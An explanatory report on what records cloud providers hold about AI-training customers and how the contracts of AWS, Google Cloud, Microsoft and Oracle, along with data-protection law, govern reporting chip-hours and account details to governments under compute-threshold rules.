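# Cloud usage records and customer content: what contracts and law let providers report to governments

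## The records a cloud provider holds and the reports governments might want

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. Providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave build data centres and sell access to the machines by the hour or the month. A company that wants to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model can rent thousands of specialised chips for a few weeks instead of buying them. In running and billing the service, the provider collects records of who the customer is, how many chips it used, for how long and at what price.

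Governments have taken an interest in these records because the most capable AI models need very large amounts of computation ("compute"), and few providers sell it at that scale. Officials who want to know who is training such models could ask the developers or the cloud providers. Whether a provider may answer, and do so regularly, depends on which records the officials want, the provider's contracts with customers, data-protection law and, in the United States, the statute that governs stored communications.

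### From sign-up to invoice

Suppose a company rents 8,192 AI chips for 60 days. It first opens an account, giving its legal name, a billing address, contact details for its administrators and a payment method. Some providers also collect tax numbers and government-issued identity documents. These details are **account data**.

The company then launches instances, which are rented physical or virtual machines. At eight chips per instance, which is common, it needs 1,024 instances. The provider's control software logs the type and number of machines, their location, the time of launch and the user who gave the command. The provider starts metering usage at launch. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour, and for reserved machines by the day or month. They also measure the data moving in and out of the cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

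The provider monitors the machines while they run, recording faults, power draw, the state of network switches and the volume of traffic between machines. Some providers also measure utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's work uses. All these machine-generated records, from launch logs to fault reports, are **operational telemetry**. At the end of the month, the provider multiplies metered quantities by prices and sends an invoice. The quantities, prices, invoices and payments make up the **billing records**.

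Many services also deliver metrics and logs to the customer's own account, where the customer can read, export or delete them. A contract can treat these **customer-held metrics** differently from the provider's internal copies, even if the figures are identical.

These records are separate from the material the company works on in the cloud. The company brings a dataset and training code, and the computation produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. All three are **customer content**, for which each provider's contract has its own defined term. Providers take steps to avoid seeing this content. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the three largest offer encryption under which only the customer holds the keys, and "confidential computing", in which isolated hardware shields data from the cloud operator even during processing. A provider can bill for every hour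 of a training run without knowing what the model learned.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest inventory of these records in *Governing Through the Cloud*, where they argued that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. For each category of record, they asked whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could falsify it.

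| Records | Examples | Already collected? | Can a customer falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data and login records | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Telemetry from the cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
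| Telemetry from each machine | Chip utilization, memory bandwidth | By some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Customer content | Code, data, training settings | No | Not assessed in the same way |

These records are awkward for a regulator to use. The quantities are reliable because the provider counts them itself and its revenue depends on the count, but the name attached to them is the easiest part of the record to fake.

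Heim and colleagues based the "already collected" column on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and on conversations with companies in the business, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. They acknowledged that no major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. The missing detail hardly matters for billing hours, because a firm that sells chip-hours must count them. It is less certain that providers already collect utilization data, which make a large difference to any figure a government would receive.

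### What the bill can establish

Regulators count compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and clouds bill in chip-hours. The conversion is short. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write it as peak operations per second, times utilization, times active seconds, times the number of chips. At a peak of about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the 60-day rental works out as follows:

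- 8,192 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 11.8 million chip-hours
- 11.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 4.2 × 10^25 operations
- 4.2 × 10^25 × 40% utilization = 1.7 × 10^25 operations

Billing records and the chip's specification are enough to calculate the 4.2 × 10^25 figure, which is the most computation the chips could have done if all of them had run at full speed for the whole rental. The 1.7 × 10^25 figure is an estimate of the computation they actually did, and calculating it also requires a measured or guessed utilization rate.

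Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Both figures exceed that threshold, but the estimate falls below it at any utilization under about 24%. Where no measurement exists, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider multiply billed hours by a default utilization, so whoever sets the default would decide many cases. Here, a default of 34%, the value in one of Heim and colleagues' worked examples, gives 1.4 × 10^25, while a default of 20% gives 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

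Even a perfect utilization figure would not prove that the company trained a model above the line. The total covers everything it ran in 60 days, which might be one training run, a dozen smaller ones, or a finished model answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues likewise treat a customer's total as an upper bound on any single job. The ceiling may also be too low, because peak speed depends on number format. The figure of 10^15 suits 16-bit arithmetic on a chip like Nvidia's H100, and 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles it. A customer working in 8-bit numbers could therefore in principle exceed the ceiling, and the invoice does not record which format was used.

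### Who, when and how much

A government might want any of three kinds of report from a cloud provider. An identity report names the customer and the people behind it. A threshold notice is a single message that a customer has used more than a set amount of compute. A usage feed gives usage figures at regular intervals, whether or not anything unusual has happened. The three draw on different records and intrude on customers to different degrees.

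Identity reports have the longest history, because banks already make something like them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government adapt the banking rule that firms must establish who their clients are. A provider would check any customer approaching a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the level of the largest models of the day. It would report customers to the government if they matched an official "high-risk" profile, which might include being on a US sanctions or export list, having close ties to a country of concern, or receiving funding from an unclear source. The provider would keep all other customers' details to itself.

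The claim that providers already know their customers' usage, and need no access to code or data, is fair as far as usage goes. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, by Heim and Egan, also points to standard billing practice as the means of tracking compute per customer. But Egan and Heim's list of possible identity requirements covers directors, senior managers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), with dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers for key personnel and owners. An ordinary sign-up form does not collect all of this. They expected customers to have it ready because their banks ask for it, which is plausible, but the provider would still be gathering new information about individuals, not just passing on what it holds. The claim that control through the cloud requires no privacy trade-off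 therefore holds for records of chip-hours but not for personal details such as home addresses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for the view that such customer checks conflict with privacy regimes.

A threshold notice can contain much less information. In the running example, a provider working from bills alone would see the maximum possible computation pass 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day of the rental, while one that measured 40% utilization would send its notice on the thirty-sixth. Heim and colleagues thought mandatory notices like this might suit large training runs, but wrote that in many cases a provider should keep the records itself and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant.

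Governments have tended to ask for more than providers' usage records contain. According to Lawfare, a 2024 US proposal on foreign cloud customers would have required reports on training runs to cover expected compute and dates, but also the underlying model and the customer's cybersecurity practices, which no billing system contains. Lu distinguishes objective metrics, such as the processing power used or the length of a run, from judgments about whether a model could serve malicious ends. A provider can copy the metrics from its own systems, but it would have to question the customer or look inside the customer's content to make the judgments.

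Europe's 10^25 presumption does not require cloud providers to report. The company that develops the model must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, and must keep records of how it estimated the compute. The annex to the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method, so a developer may start from the same chip-hours that appear on its cloud bill. A notice from the cloud provider would serve as a cross-check on the developer's own. Such notices would also be frequent. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. The corresponding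 US threshold, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, was 10^26, more than double the example's ceiling.

People now worry about inference, the running of a finished model, as well as training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that clouds track inference and report customers who use more compute on it than was used to train the model, by a set margin. Customers who are authorised or whom the authorities trust would be exempt.

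The most developed and most recent plan for a usage feed comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who propose that cloud providers report the total operations each customer used, twice a year, to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. The provider would compile allocation logs, billing records and, where it has them, utilization or power readings, then check the sum against total billed hours. They would limit the scheme to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions, and they rate it "relatively invasive" and only moderately effective. The plan also assumes a change in law, since US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing mandatory logs that tie compute to identity and that regulators inspect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses customer checks and reports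 of compute consumed as ways to verify a treaty, and concedes that both depend on providers' cooperation.

Chinese operators already report their total computing capacity every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). These reports show how much hardware exists in a region but not who rents it. Reporting usage by customer would require more detail, which some cloud providers already produce for their own commercial reasons. In a survey of 50 providers, *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) found 15 that claim to offer emissions reports for individual customers. Google Cloud's monthly reports break emissions down by billing account, project, service and region. These reports measure carbon rather than chip-hours, and they go to the customer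 rather than a ministry. Still, a provider that can divide its emissions among accounts each month has already done much of the bookkeeping it would need to report usage by customer.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through billing records and metadata "currently deployable", the top of a four-step scale, and customer identification one step lower. The rating rests largely on Heim and colleagues' work, so it does not independently confirm their findings. Ansari's main reservation is that each provider sees only its own records. If the company in the example split its job evenly between two clouds, each would estimate 8.5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization, and neither would report that the job had crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim, like Avellar and Grunewald, say providers should address this problem by sharing information with one another,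 but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing.

### Compulsion, persons and roles

A provider makes a **compelled disclosure** when a statute, court order or other binding demand obliges it to hand over records. It makes a **voluntary disclosure** when nothing obliges it to, even if an official has asked. **Compliance reporting** means supplying records under a standing duty or programme, rather than in response to a demand about one case, such as prosecutors' demand for one customer's invoices. Both compliance reporting and one-off disclosures can be compelled or voluntary. For example, a cloud provider that agreed to send a ministry quarterly figures without any legal duty to do so would be making voluntary disclosures on a schedule.

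**Personal data**, in European data-protection law, means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A company is not a person in this sense, and Heim and colleagues relied on this when they argued that reports about a few large corporate customers would meet fewer privacy constraints. The statement that a corporation used 11.8 million chip-hours is, on its face, about the corporation, but the log entry naming the engineer who launched the machines is also about the engineer.

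The same law assigns duties by role. A **controller** decides why and how to use personal data, and a **processor** handles the data on a controller's instructions. A cloud provider can be both for the same customer. It is a processor for the patient files it stores on a hospital's instructions, but a controller for the hospital administrator's email address if it decides to keep that address with the invoices for its own purposes.

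## What contracts count as customer content

No major cloud contract treats a bill for 11.8 million chip-hours as customer content, but it is less clear what the bill does count as. Each provider writes its own definitions and makes its strictest promises about content, so a customer who objects to a report must first work out which defined term covers the record.

### Amazon's terms

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer agreement (AWS, 2026) defines "Content" as software, data, text, audio, video or images. "Your Content" is any Content that the customer or its users transfer to AWS for processing, storage or hosting, plus any computational results they derive from it by using the services. For the company renting 8,192 chips, Your Content includes the dataset and training code it transferred, and the finished weights, which are a computational result.

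AWS expressly excludes "Account Information" from Your Content. Account Information means information about the customer that the customer provides in connection with creating or administering the account, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing information. That definition covers a card number but not a count of chip-hours, because AWS measures the chip-hours and the customer learns the count from AWS.

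AWS (2026) covers usage figures in a different document, its service terms of May 2026, which define "Individualized Usage Data" as data about a customer's use of the services that are "specifically identified" with its account. The term appears in a promise not to compete with customers' products. The next clause, on improving the services, refers more loosely to how customers use and interact with them. Chip-hours listed against an account number are Individualized Usage Data. The total for a whole data centre is not, and a total for one very large customer, reported without its name, probably isn't either, even if an informed reader could guess who it was.

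The service terms also exclude resource identifiers, metadata tags, access controls, permissions and similar management records from Your Content. Under the AWS agreement, the service terms prevail where the two documents conflict, so the exclusion should hold even if a customer argues that by typing in the tags it transferred text to AWS in the ordinary sense. Sinnet, which operates the Beijing region, has nearly identical wording in its own terms.

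AWS used to call this remaining data "Service Attributes". An older agreement, which AWS made with a company that later filed it with the US securities regulator, has a section under that name covering usage data related to an account, including tags, permissions and usage statistics. According to AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026), the company removed references to the term in February 2022 because some customers found them confusing. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an August 2026 edition of the customer agreement that changed the rules for deciding a customer's country and the layout of some tables, but not the definitions of content.

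### Google's two terms

In its terms of service, Google Cloud calls content "Customer Data" and defines it as data that customers or their users provide to Google through the services under the account, plus data they derive from that data by using the services. Trained weights count as content under the second part of this definition, which covers the same kind of data as AWS's "computational results".

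For its own records Google uses "Service Data". The privacy notice from Google Cloud lists five kinds:

- account information
- payments and transactions
- settings and configurations, including resource identifiers
- technical and operational details, such as usage, crash reports and performance metrics
- the customer's communications with Google

This list covers only *personal information*, so it is not a complete inventory of what a provider holds about a customer. The sentence that introduces it defines Service Data as personal information that Google collects or generates while providing and administering the services, excluding Customer Data. Google's August 2023 notice had the same limit (Google Cloud, 2023). According to ConductAtlas, the October 2026 edition added a section on Turkish law.

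The narrower reading of Google's list, which covers only information that relates to a person, seems better to me, but only because the rest of the notice supports it. The list includes "usage" and "quality and performance metrics" without adding "where these relate to a person", so a corporate customer might reasonably take the notice to cover its chip-hours.

Google addresses the notice to individual users and refers separately to "your organization". It also describes aggregating or anonymizing Service Data "to eliminate personal information", which implies that the remaining figures are not personal information.

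### Microsoft, Oracle and the ISO categories

Microsoft's data protection addendum, the contract annex on how it handles customer and personal data, has for several years defined Customer Data as the data and software that a customer provides to Microsoft through its use of an online service. The addendum also covers data "generated, derived or collected by Microsoft", but only in describing the personal data Microsoft processes. Chip-hours that identify no person are therefore treated much as they are at Google. Microsoft has partly closed this gap with a wider term, "Processed Data", which includes any other data it processes that are the customer's confidential information.

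Oracle's Cloud Services Agreement defines "Your Content" as the software, data and other material that the customer or its users provide and that they store in or run on the services. Oracle uses the term "Service Analyses" for the statistics and other information it compiles about the performance, operation and use of its services, whether or not that information relates to a person.

| Provider | Term for content | Other terms | Where a company's chip-hours fall |
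|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | "Your Content": what the customer transfers in, and "any computational results" it derives | "Account Information": "information about you that you provide to us"; "Individualized Usage Data": usage data "specifically identified with your AWS account" | Individualized Usage Data |
| Google Cloud | "Customer Data": "data provided to Google by Customer or End Users", and data they derive from it | "Service Data": "personal information Google collects or generates" | Neither term, unless the record identifies a person |
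| Microsoft | "Customer Data": data and software the customer provides through the service | Personal data "generated, derived or collected by Microsoft"; "Processed Data" | Outside Customer Data; inside Processed Data if personal or confidential |
| Oracle | "Your Content": material the customer provides and stores in or runs on the services | "Service Analyses": information on performance, operation and use | Service Analyses |

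The international standard ISO/IEC 19944-1 defines categories that leave fewer gaps. It divides cloud data into customer content data, derived data, cloud service provider data and account data. Derived data are data under the provider's control that result from the customer's interaction with the service, such as a log of who used which functions and when. Provider data concern the operation of the service, such as failure rates and data-centre utilization. One customer's chip-hours fit best under derived data, and the power draw of a whole data hall fits best under provider data. Neither category depends on whether a person can be identified. However, the standard binds a provider only if the provider adopts it in a contract, and the AWS and Google definitions use none of its four labels.

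### Confidentiality as a second line of defence

A usage figure that falls outside the content definitions might still be confidential. Google Cloud defines Confidential Information as information that one party discloses to the other and that is marked confidential or would normally be considered confidential in the circumstances. Customer Data counts as the customer's Confidential Information, with the usual exceptions for information that is public or that the recipient obtained independently.

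Suppose the company in the example tells Google's sales staff in January that it will need 8,192 chips for a training run starting in March. The company has disclosed its plan, which is probably confidential. In March, Google's meters record 8,192 chips running. Google can argue that nobody disclosed this figure to it, because under its terms its own measurement tools determine usage. The company can answer that it disclosed its usage by using the service. The wording allows both arguments, so the same number may be confidential in an email but not in a usage log.

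AWS customers have fewer contract terms to rely on. The standard AWS agreement has a confidentiality clause that requires customers to protect AWS's information, but no matching clause that requires AWS to protect theirs. A customer that wants its usage kept secret needs a separate non-disclosure agreement or a negotiated contract.

Companies that rent thousands of chips often have a signed offline agreement with their provider. At Google, such an agreement overrides the online terms for the same account. At CoreWeave, a specialist AI-chip cloud, committed contracts brought in 96% of revenue in 2024, according to its share prospectus. The definitions that apply to the customers most likely to appear in a government report may therefore be in private documents.

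Providers can also change their standard terms. AWS may change its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately unless AWS emails customers a different effective date. Google generally allows 30 days before material changes to its main terms take effect. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded two editions of the AWS service terms dated three days apart in August 2026. A provider could therefore clarify its wording before it began regular reports without renegotiating with each customer on standard terms.

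### Checkpoints, names and logs

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run's progress. Checkpoints are content under the AWS and Google definitions because the customer derived them from data and code it brought in. Microsoft's and Oracle's definitions don't mention results in the same way, but the most natural reading is that a customer provides a checkpoint to the service when its program writes the file to rented storage.

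The checkpoint file is content, but its size is a usage figure. Providers charge for storage by volume, so they have to know how many bytes a customer is storing. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and the provider can read that figure from the storage meter without opening the file.

Resource names cause more trouble than files because they can reveal confidential information but may not count as customer content. If the company names a storage bucket "falcon-7-medical-pretrain" after an unannounced model, the name reveals a product line and the stage of work. AWS treats that name as a resource identifier, not as Your Content. It advises customers to keep confidential or sensitive information out of such items, so a careful customer would use a random string as the name.

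The same name, "falcon-7-medical-pretrain", is harder to classify at Google. It meets the definition of Customer Data because the customer provided it through the service. However, Google's privacy notice lists resource identifiers under Service Data, even though Service Data excludes Customer Data and covers only personal information, and this name identifies nobody. The name is probably Customer Data. Google Cloud's terms of service do not incorporate the privacy notice, so a list in the notice probably does not narrow a definition in the contract. Even if it did, the name of an unannounced product would normally count as confidential.

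Managed training services mix customer content and the provider's operational records in a single log. Such a service starts the machines, runs the customer's code and collects whatever the code prints. One line might show that the model's error fell to 1.92 at step 40,000, and the next might show that the service replaced a failed machine. The first line is content under the AWS and Google definitions because the customer's computation produced it, while the second describes the provider's own operations. A provider that wanted to report faults or running time from this log would have to separate the two kinds of lines first.

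The settings that a customer submits with a managed job also fall into both categories. The number of machines belongs with AWS's excluded items because it concerns managing AWS resources. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, concerns the model and looks more like data the customer transferred for processing. Heim and colleagues put training settings among the content that providers do not collect, which is a fair description when a customer rents bare machines. A managed service, however, has to receive the settings to run the job.

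The AWS agreement gives Content stored in Simple Storage Service as an example of Your Content. If a customer exports its usage report to a storage bucket there, the exported copy is arguably content, while AWS's internal copy of the same figures remains usage data. A rule against disclosing the customer's copy would do little to keep the figures from a government, because AWS could supply them from its own billing system.

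### Utilization and inferred model size

Either the provider reads a utilization figure from the host, which is the hardware and software beneath the customer's machine, or a small monitoring program called an agent reads it from inside the machine.

A host reading is the provider's own measurement. At AWS it would be Individualized Usage Data once AWS linked it to the account, and at Google it would be a performance metric, covered by the privacy notice only if it related to a person. A reading from an agent that the customer installed fits both companies' definitions of content, because the customer's software produced it and sent it to the service. Identical readings taken from the same chip at the same time can therefore have different contractual status, depending on whether the provider or the customer's software took them.

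This is a practical problem because providers often can't read utilization directly. On many rented machines, the provider gives the customer's virtual machine direct access to the chip, and the driver that reports utilization runs there, under the customer's control. The provider can still estimate utilization from power draw, which it can measure from outside. But if the only direct reading comes from the customer's monitoring agent, a provider that copied it into a government report would be disclosing customer content.

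The last case involves a number that the customer never supplied and no meter recorded. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at six operations per parameter (a weight, in effect) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A provider that estimates 1.7 × 10^25 operations for the 60-day rental can work backwards to the size of the model if it guesses how much data the customer used:

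- 20 tokens per parameter: √(1.7 × 10^25 ÷ 120) ≈ 380 billion parameters
- 100 tokens per parameter: √(1.7 × 10^25 ÷ 600) ≈ 170 billion parameters

Both figures assume that the whole rental was used for one training run and that the model uses all its parameters on every token, which many large models do not. The storage meter could help distinguish between them. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model would take up about 760 gigabytes and the smaller about 340, though checkpoints often hold extra training data that make them several times bigger.

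An estimate like this reveals something about the customer's content, but it isn't customer content under the AWS or Google definitions. Both definitions include results that the *customer* or its users derive, but the provider derived this estimate. At AWS, the estimate arguably becomes Individualized Usage Data when AWS attaches it to an account, although "380 billion parameters" describes the customer's product more than its use of the service. Google Cloud lists inferences as a category of Service Data in a table written for US state privacy laws, with aggregated performance metrics for a new product feature as the example. But Service Data is still limited to personal information, so it doesn't include an inference about a corporation's model.

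The provider could settle the question by opening the checkpoint and counting the parameters. It would then be using customer content, and the protections for content would apply.

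## What providers may do with usage and account data

AWS's strictest promise would apply if a government wanted the checkpoint itself. AWS promises not to disclose Your Content to any government or third party except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order, and to tell the customer about the demand unless the law or the order forbids it. AWS adds in its *Data Privacy FAQs* that it will try to send the government body to the customer instead. If it still has to hand over content, it will give the customer reasonable notice so that they can seek a protective order.

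These promises do not cover the invoice for 11.8 million chip-hours or the billing address on it. Other clauses govern those records, and they differ greatly among AWS, Google and Microsoft.

### AWS and the word "appropriate"

AWS promises to use Account Information only in accordance with its privacy notice. Under its *Privacy Notice* (2025), AWS releases "account and other personal information" when it believes release is "appropriate to comply with the law". It may also do so to enforce its terms, or to protect the rights, property or security of AWS, its customers or others. The wording about complying with the law also appeared in AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2020).

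"Appropriate" is a weaker standard than "necessary", which AWS applies to content. Suppose an agency asks for records under a statute that probably covers cloud providers, though no court has decided this. AWS could reasonably believe that releasing the administrator's name was appropriate, but it would struggle to show that releasing the training data was necessary. Even to release the name, AWS needs a law to comply with or an interest to protect, so the clause doesn't cover a letter that involves neither. AWS promises to give people notice of any other sharing and a chance to refuse it.

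The AWS privacy notice covers information about people but not about companies. Its examples of automatically collected information include use of AWS services, error reports and logs. The log entry naming the engineer who launched the 1,024 instances therefore comes under the notice, but the company's total chip-hours do not.

To protect its total chip-hours, a customer has only AWS's promise not to use Individualized Usage Data to compete with the customer. AWS could send the total to a ministry without breaking that promise, because the promise doesn't mention disclosure and a ministry doesn't compete with an AI company.

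Customers once had slightly stronger grounds to object to how AWS used their usage data. In a clause on what it then called Service Attributes, AWS (2020) said it processed usage data for billing and administration. A customer could have argued that this ruled out other purposes, although the clause was mostly about the regions where AWS could process the data. The usage figure a government is most likely to want now has less contractual protection than anything else AWS holds about the customer.

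### Google and the word "enforceable"

Google Cloud lists seven purposes for using Service Data, most of which concern running, improving, supporting and securing its services. The last is complying with legal obligations. Google's examples are responding to legal process or an "enforceable governmental request" and keeping financial records.

Google shares Service Data with outside organizations only in listed cases. It may share the data with a government only if it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to comply with "applicable law, regulation, legal process, or enforceable governmental request". A statute requiring regular reports would count as applicable law, so a government agency would not need to send a request each time. A letter the agency has no power to enforce would not meet the condition.

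Another, wider case on the list lets Google share Service Data to protect the rights, property or safety of the company, its customers, its users or the public, "as required or permitted by law". The word "permitted" means that Google can act without an order. If it saw signs that a customer was using rented chips to attack a power grid, it could tell the authorities that day. Regular reports on every large customer would be harder to justify under this clause, because Google would need to believe that they were reasonably necessary to prevent harm, and most large training runs show no sign of harm. AWS may release personal information on a similar ground, but it only has to believe that release is "appropriate".

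Google publishes the number and type of government requests in a transparency report. Its rules on sharing Service Data include no promise to warn the customer or to redirect the agency.

Google will also share Service Data with consent. Google addresses the notice to individual users, so the consent appears to be the engineer's or the administrator's, and an employer can't safely assume it may consent for its staff. An organization that signs a separate Service Data Addendum becomes the controller of the Service Data from the services the addendum covers. For that organization's users, a supplemental notice of Google's purposes replaces the seven standard ones.

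All of this concerns personal information. To keep its total chip-hours confidential, a corporate customer must rely on Google's confidentiality clause, which may or may not cover a figure that Google measured itself.

### Microsoft's closed list

Microsoft (2025) takes a different approach in the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum. It may process Customer Data and personal data to provide its products on the customer's documented instructions, and for "business operations" that go with providing them. The addendum limits those operations to four purposes:

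- billing and account management
- compensation, such as sales commissions
- internal reporting and business modelling, including capacity planning
- financial reporting

Microsoft rules out any purpose for its business operations beyond the four it lists. Unlike Google, it does not list compliance with legal obligations. Microsoft can still make a report that the law requires, because it separately promises to obey the laws that apply to its services and allows itself disclosures "required by law". The omission matters when no law requires the report. Microsoft could not then describe the work as compliance, and "financial reporting" hardly covers a ministry's count of AI chips.

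Customers also authorize Microsoft to turn usage logs containing pseudonymized identifiers (codes that stand in for names) into aggregate figures that identify no one, but only for the same four purposes. Compiling a national total of chip-hours from such logs solely to send it to a ministry would be a fifth purpose. If Microsoft had already produced the total for capacity planning, it would have a better case for sending it, because the finished number is no longer personal data and identifies no customer.

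Microsoft may disclose Processed Data only as the customer directs, as the addendum describes, or as the law requires. A company's chip-hours count as Processed Data only if they are confidential. The confidentiality clause in a customer agreement that Microsoft used in a UK public contract covers non-public information designated as confidential. A company that wants this protection for its chip-hours would be wise to designate them as confidential in writing.

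Microsoft's response to a request for Processed Data depends on who sends it. If a law-enforcement agency demands the data, Microsoft will try to redirect the agency to the customer and will disclose only what the law requires. If compelled to disclose, it will notify the customer and provide a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids this. If anyone else asks, Microsoft will notify the customer when it receives the request and will reject the request unless the law requires compliance. A customer should therefore hear about an AI regulator's request even if Microsoft refuses it, but Microsoft has not promised to mention a police request that it turned away.

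Microsoft adds limits that the AWS and Google terms described above lack. It will not give any third party "direct, indirect, blanket, or unfettered access" to Processed Data. It will not give access if it knows the recipient will use the data for purposes other than those in the request, which could matter if an AI regulator planned to pass usage figures to the tax authorities. It also accepts legal disclosure requirements only if the law respects fundamental rights and goes no further than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

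Microsoft revises the addendum regularly, and its *Licensing Resources and Documents* page dates the latest English edition November 2026. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) described the promises about law enforcement as unchanged in the May 2026 edition, so they stayed in place through at least one revision after April 2025.

### A statute, a letter and an invitation

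Three requests for records about the company in the running example show where these clauses differ. In the first, a statute requires cloud providers to report twice a year the name and chip-hours of every customer above a compute threshold. In the second, an agency writes to the provider asking for the company's chip-hours and its administrator's contact details, but cites no power to compel an answer. In the third, a ministry invites providers to send it quarterly figures on their largest customers, though no law requires them to.

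| Request | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute requires the report | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the law is proportionate |
| Letter asks for the company's chip-hours | No promise against it | Depends on whether metered usage is confidential | Refused if the figure is confidential |
| Letter asks for the administrator's details | Only to protect someone or enforce AWS's terms | Only on a listed ground, such as preventing harm | Basic contact details permitted |
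| Voluntary programme covers the company's chip-hours | No promise against it | Depends on whether metered usage is confidential | Only if the customer directs it, where the figure is confidential |
| Voluntary programme covers the administrator's details | Notice and a chance to refuse | Consent | Only if the customer directs it |

A statute requiring providers to report raises little difficulty under the AWS and Google contracts. Microsoft's ban on "blanket" access, however, has no exception for access that the law requires. A report of a few fixed figures on customers above a threshold is probably not blanket access, but giving officials a login to the billing system would be. A list of every customer's monthly usage falls between the two. Microsoft would presumably obey a valid statute even if its addendum prohibited the disclosure, and a court would be unlikely to make it pay damages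 for doing so.

None of the three companies limits "law" to a particular country's law in these clauses. The AWS contract could therefore let AWS disclose a French customer's records under a US statute, though European law might not allow the transfer. Only Microsoft's terms include a test of whether the law itself is fair.

A standing duty to report also fits badly with providers' promises to notify customers, which they wrote with individual demands in mind. Microsoft's promise to tell customers about requests from bodies other than law enforcement takes effect when a request arrives. If a statute sets two reporting dates a year, Microsoft may never receive a request, and the customer might learn that it is in the report only by reading the statute.

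AWS has not promised to withhold the chip-hours, but it restricts what it may do with the administrator's details. Microsoft must withhold the chip-hours if they are confidential, but it may give out the customer's "basic contact information" so that the agency can approach the customer directly. An agency that sent the same letter to both companies could therefore get only the chip-hours from AWS and only the contact information from Microsoft.

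An agency can also put pressure on a customer through the provider's right to end the contract. AWS may terminate a customer's agreement immediately, on notice, to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Unlike the rule on disclosing content, this clause doesn't require the request to be binding. An agency that could not obtain the company's training data with a letter could still, in principle, use one to get its account closed. Few providers would want to lose a customer of this size over an informal request, but the company would know about the clause when negotiating with the agency.

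The voluntary programme would be simplest to run if the ministry approached the customers first. Each company could direct its provider to send the figures, which would satisfy Microsoft's rule and avoid the argument about confidentiality at Google. This is realistic for a few dozen companies that rent thousands of chips. However, a company with something to hide would decline, whereas AWS could report that company's chip-hours without asking it.

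A ministry might also want to know what the company was training, which the provider's metering data cannot show. The service terms give AWS a limited right to find out. Customers must supply information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to verify their compliance with the agreement, which requires them to obey the laws that apply to their use of the services. If a statute required developers to register large training runs, AWS could ask the company for proof of registration. It could not use this clause to collect model descriptions for a voluntary programme, because it would not need them to verify compliance.

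### What silence allows

AWS has made no promise about disclosing a company's usage figures, but that doesn't quite settle whether it may disclose them. The usual starting point is that a business may use its own records as it likes unless a law or a promise stops it. AWS owns the systems that measure usage and the figures they produce.

A customer could argue that a cloud contract carries an unwritten duty of secrecy. English courts have read such a duty into banking contracts since *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* in 1924, with exceptions that include legal compulsion and a duty to the public. The analogy is reasonable, since a cloud provider learns about a customer's business in much the way a bank does. But AWS wrote detailed promises about content, shorter ones about account information and almost nothing about usage. The gap looks deliberate, which weakens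 the case for an implied duty.

The standard AWS agreement also replaces all earlier understandings between AWS and the customer, written or verbal, so a salesperson's assurance that "we never share usage figures" would be hard to enforce. The customer cannot add a confidentiality term in a purchase order or procurement questionnaire either, because AWS rejects such additions in advance.

The one-sided confidentiality clause binds customers for five years after the agreement ends. It also forbids them to communicate publicly about their use of the services. On a literal reading, a customer may not announce in a press release how many chips it rented, even though AWS may tell a ministry.

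In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act places some limits on providers by prohibiting deceptive acts in commerce. The Commission has long applied it to companies that break promises in their privacy notices. The test is roughly whether a statement or omission would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. AWS states in its privacy notice that it shares personal information only as described there. That statement would be false if AWS joined a voluntary reporting programme and included the names of customers' engineers without disclosing it.

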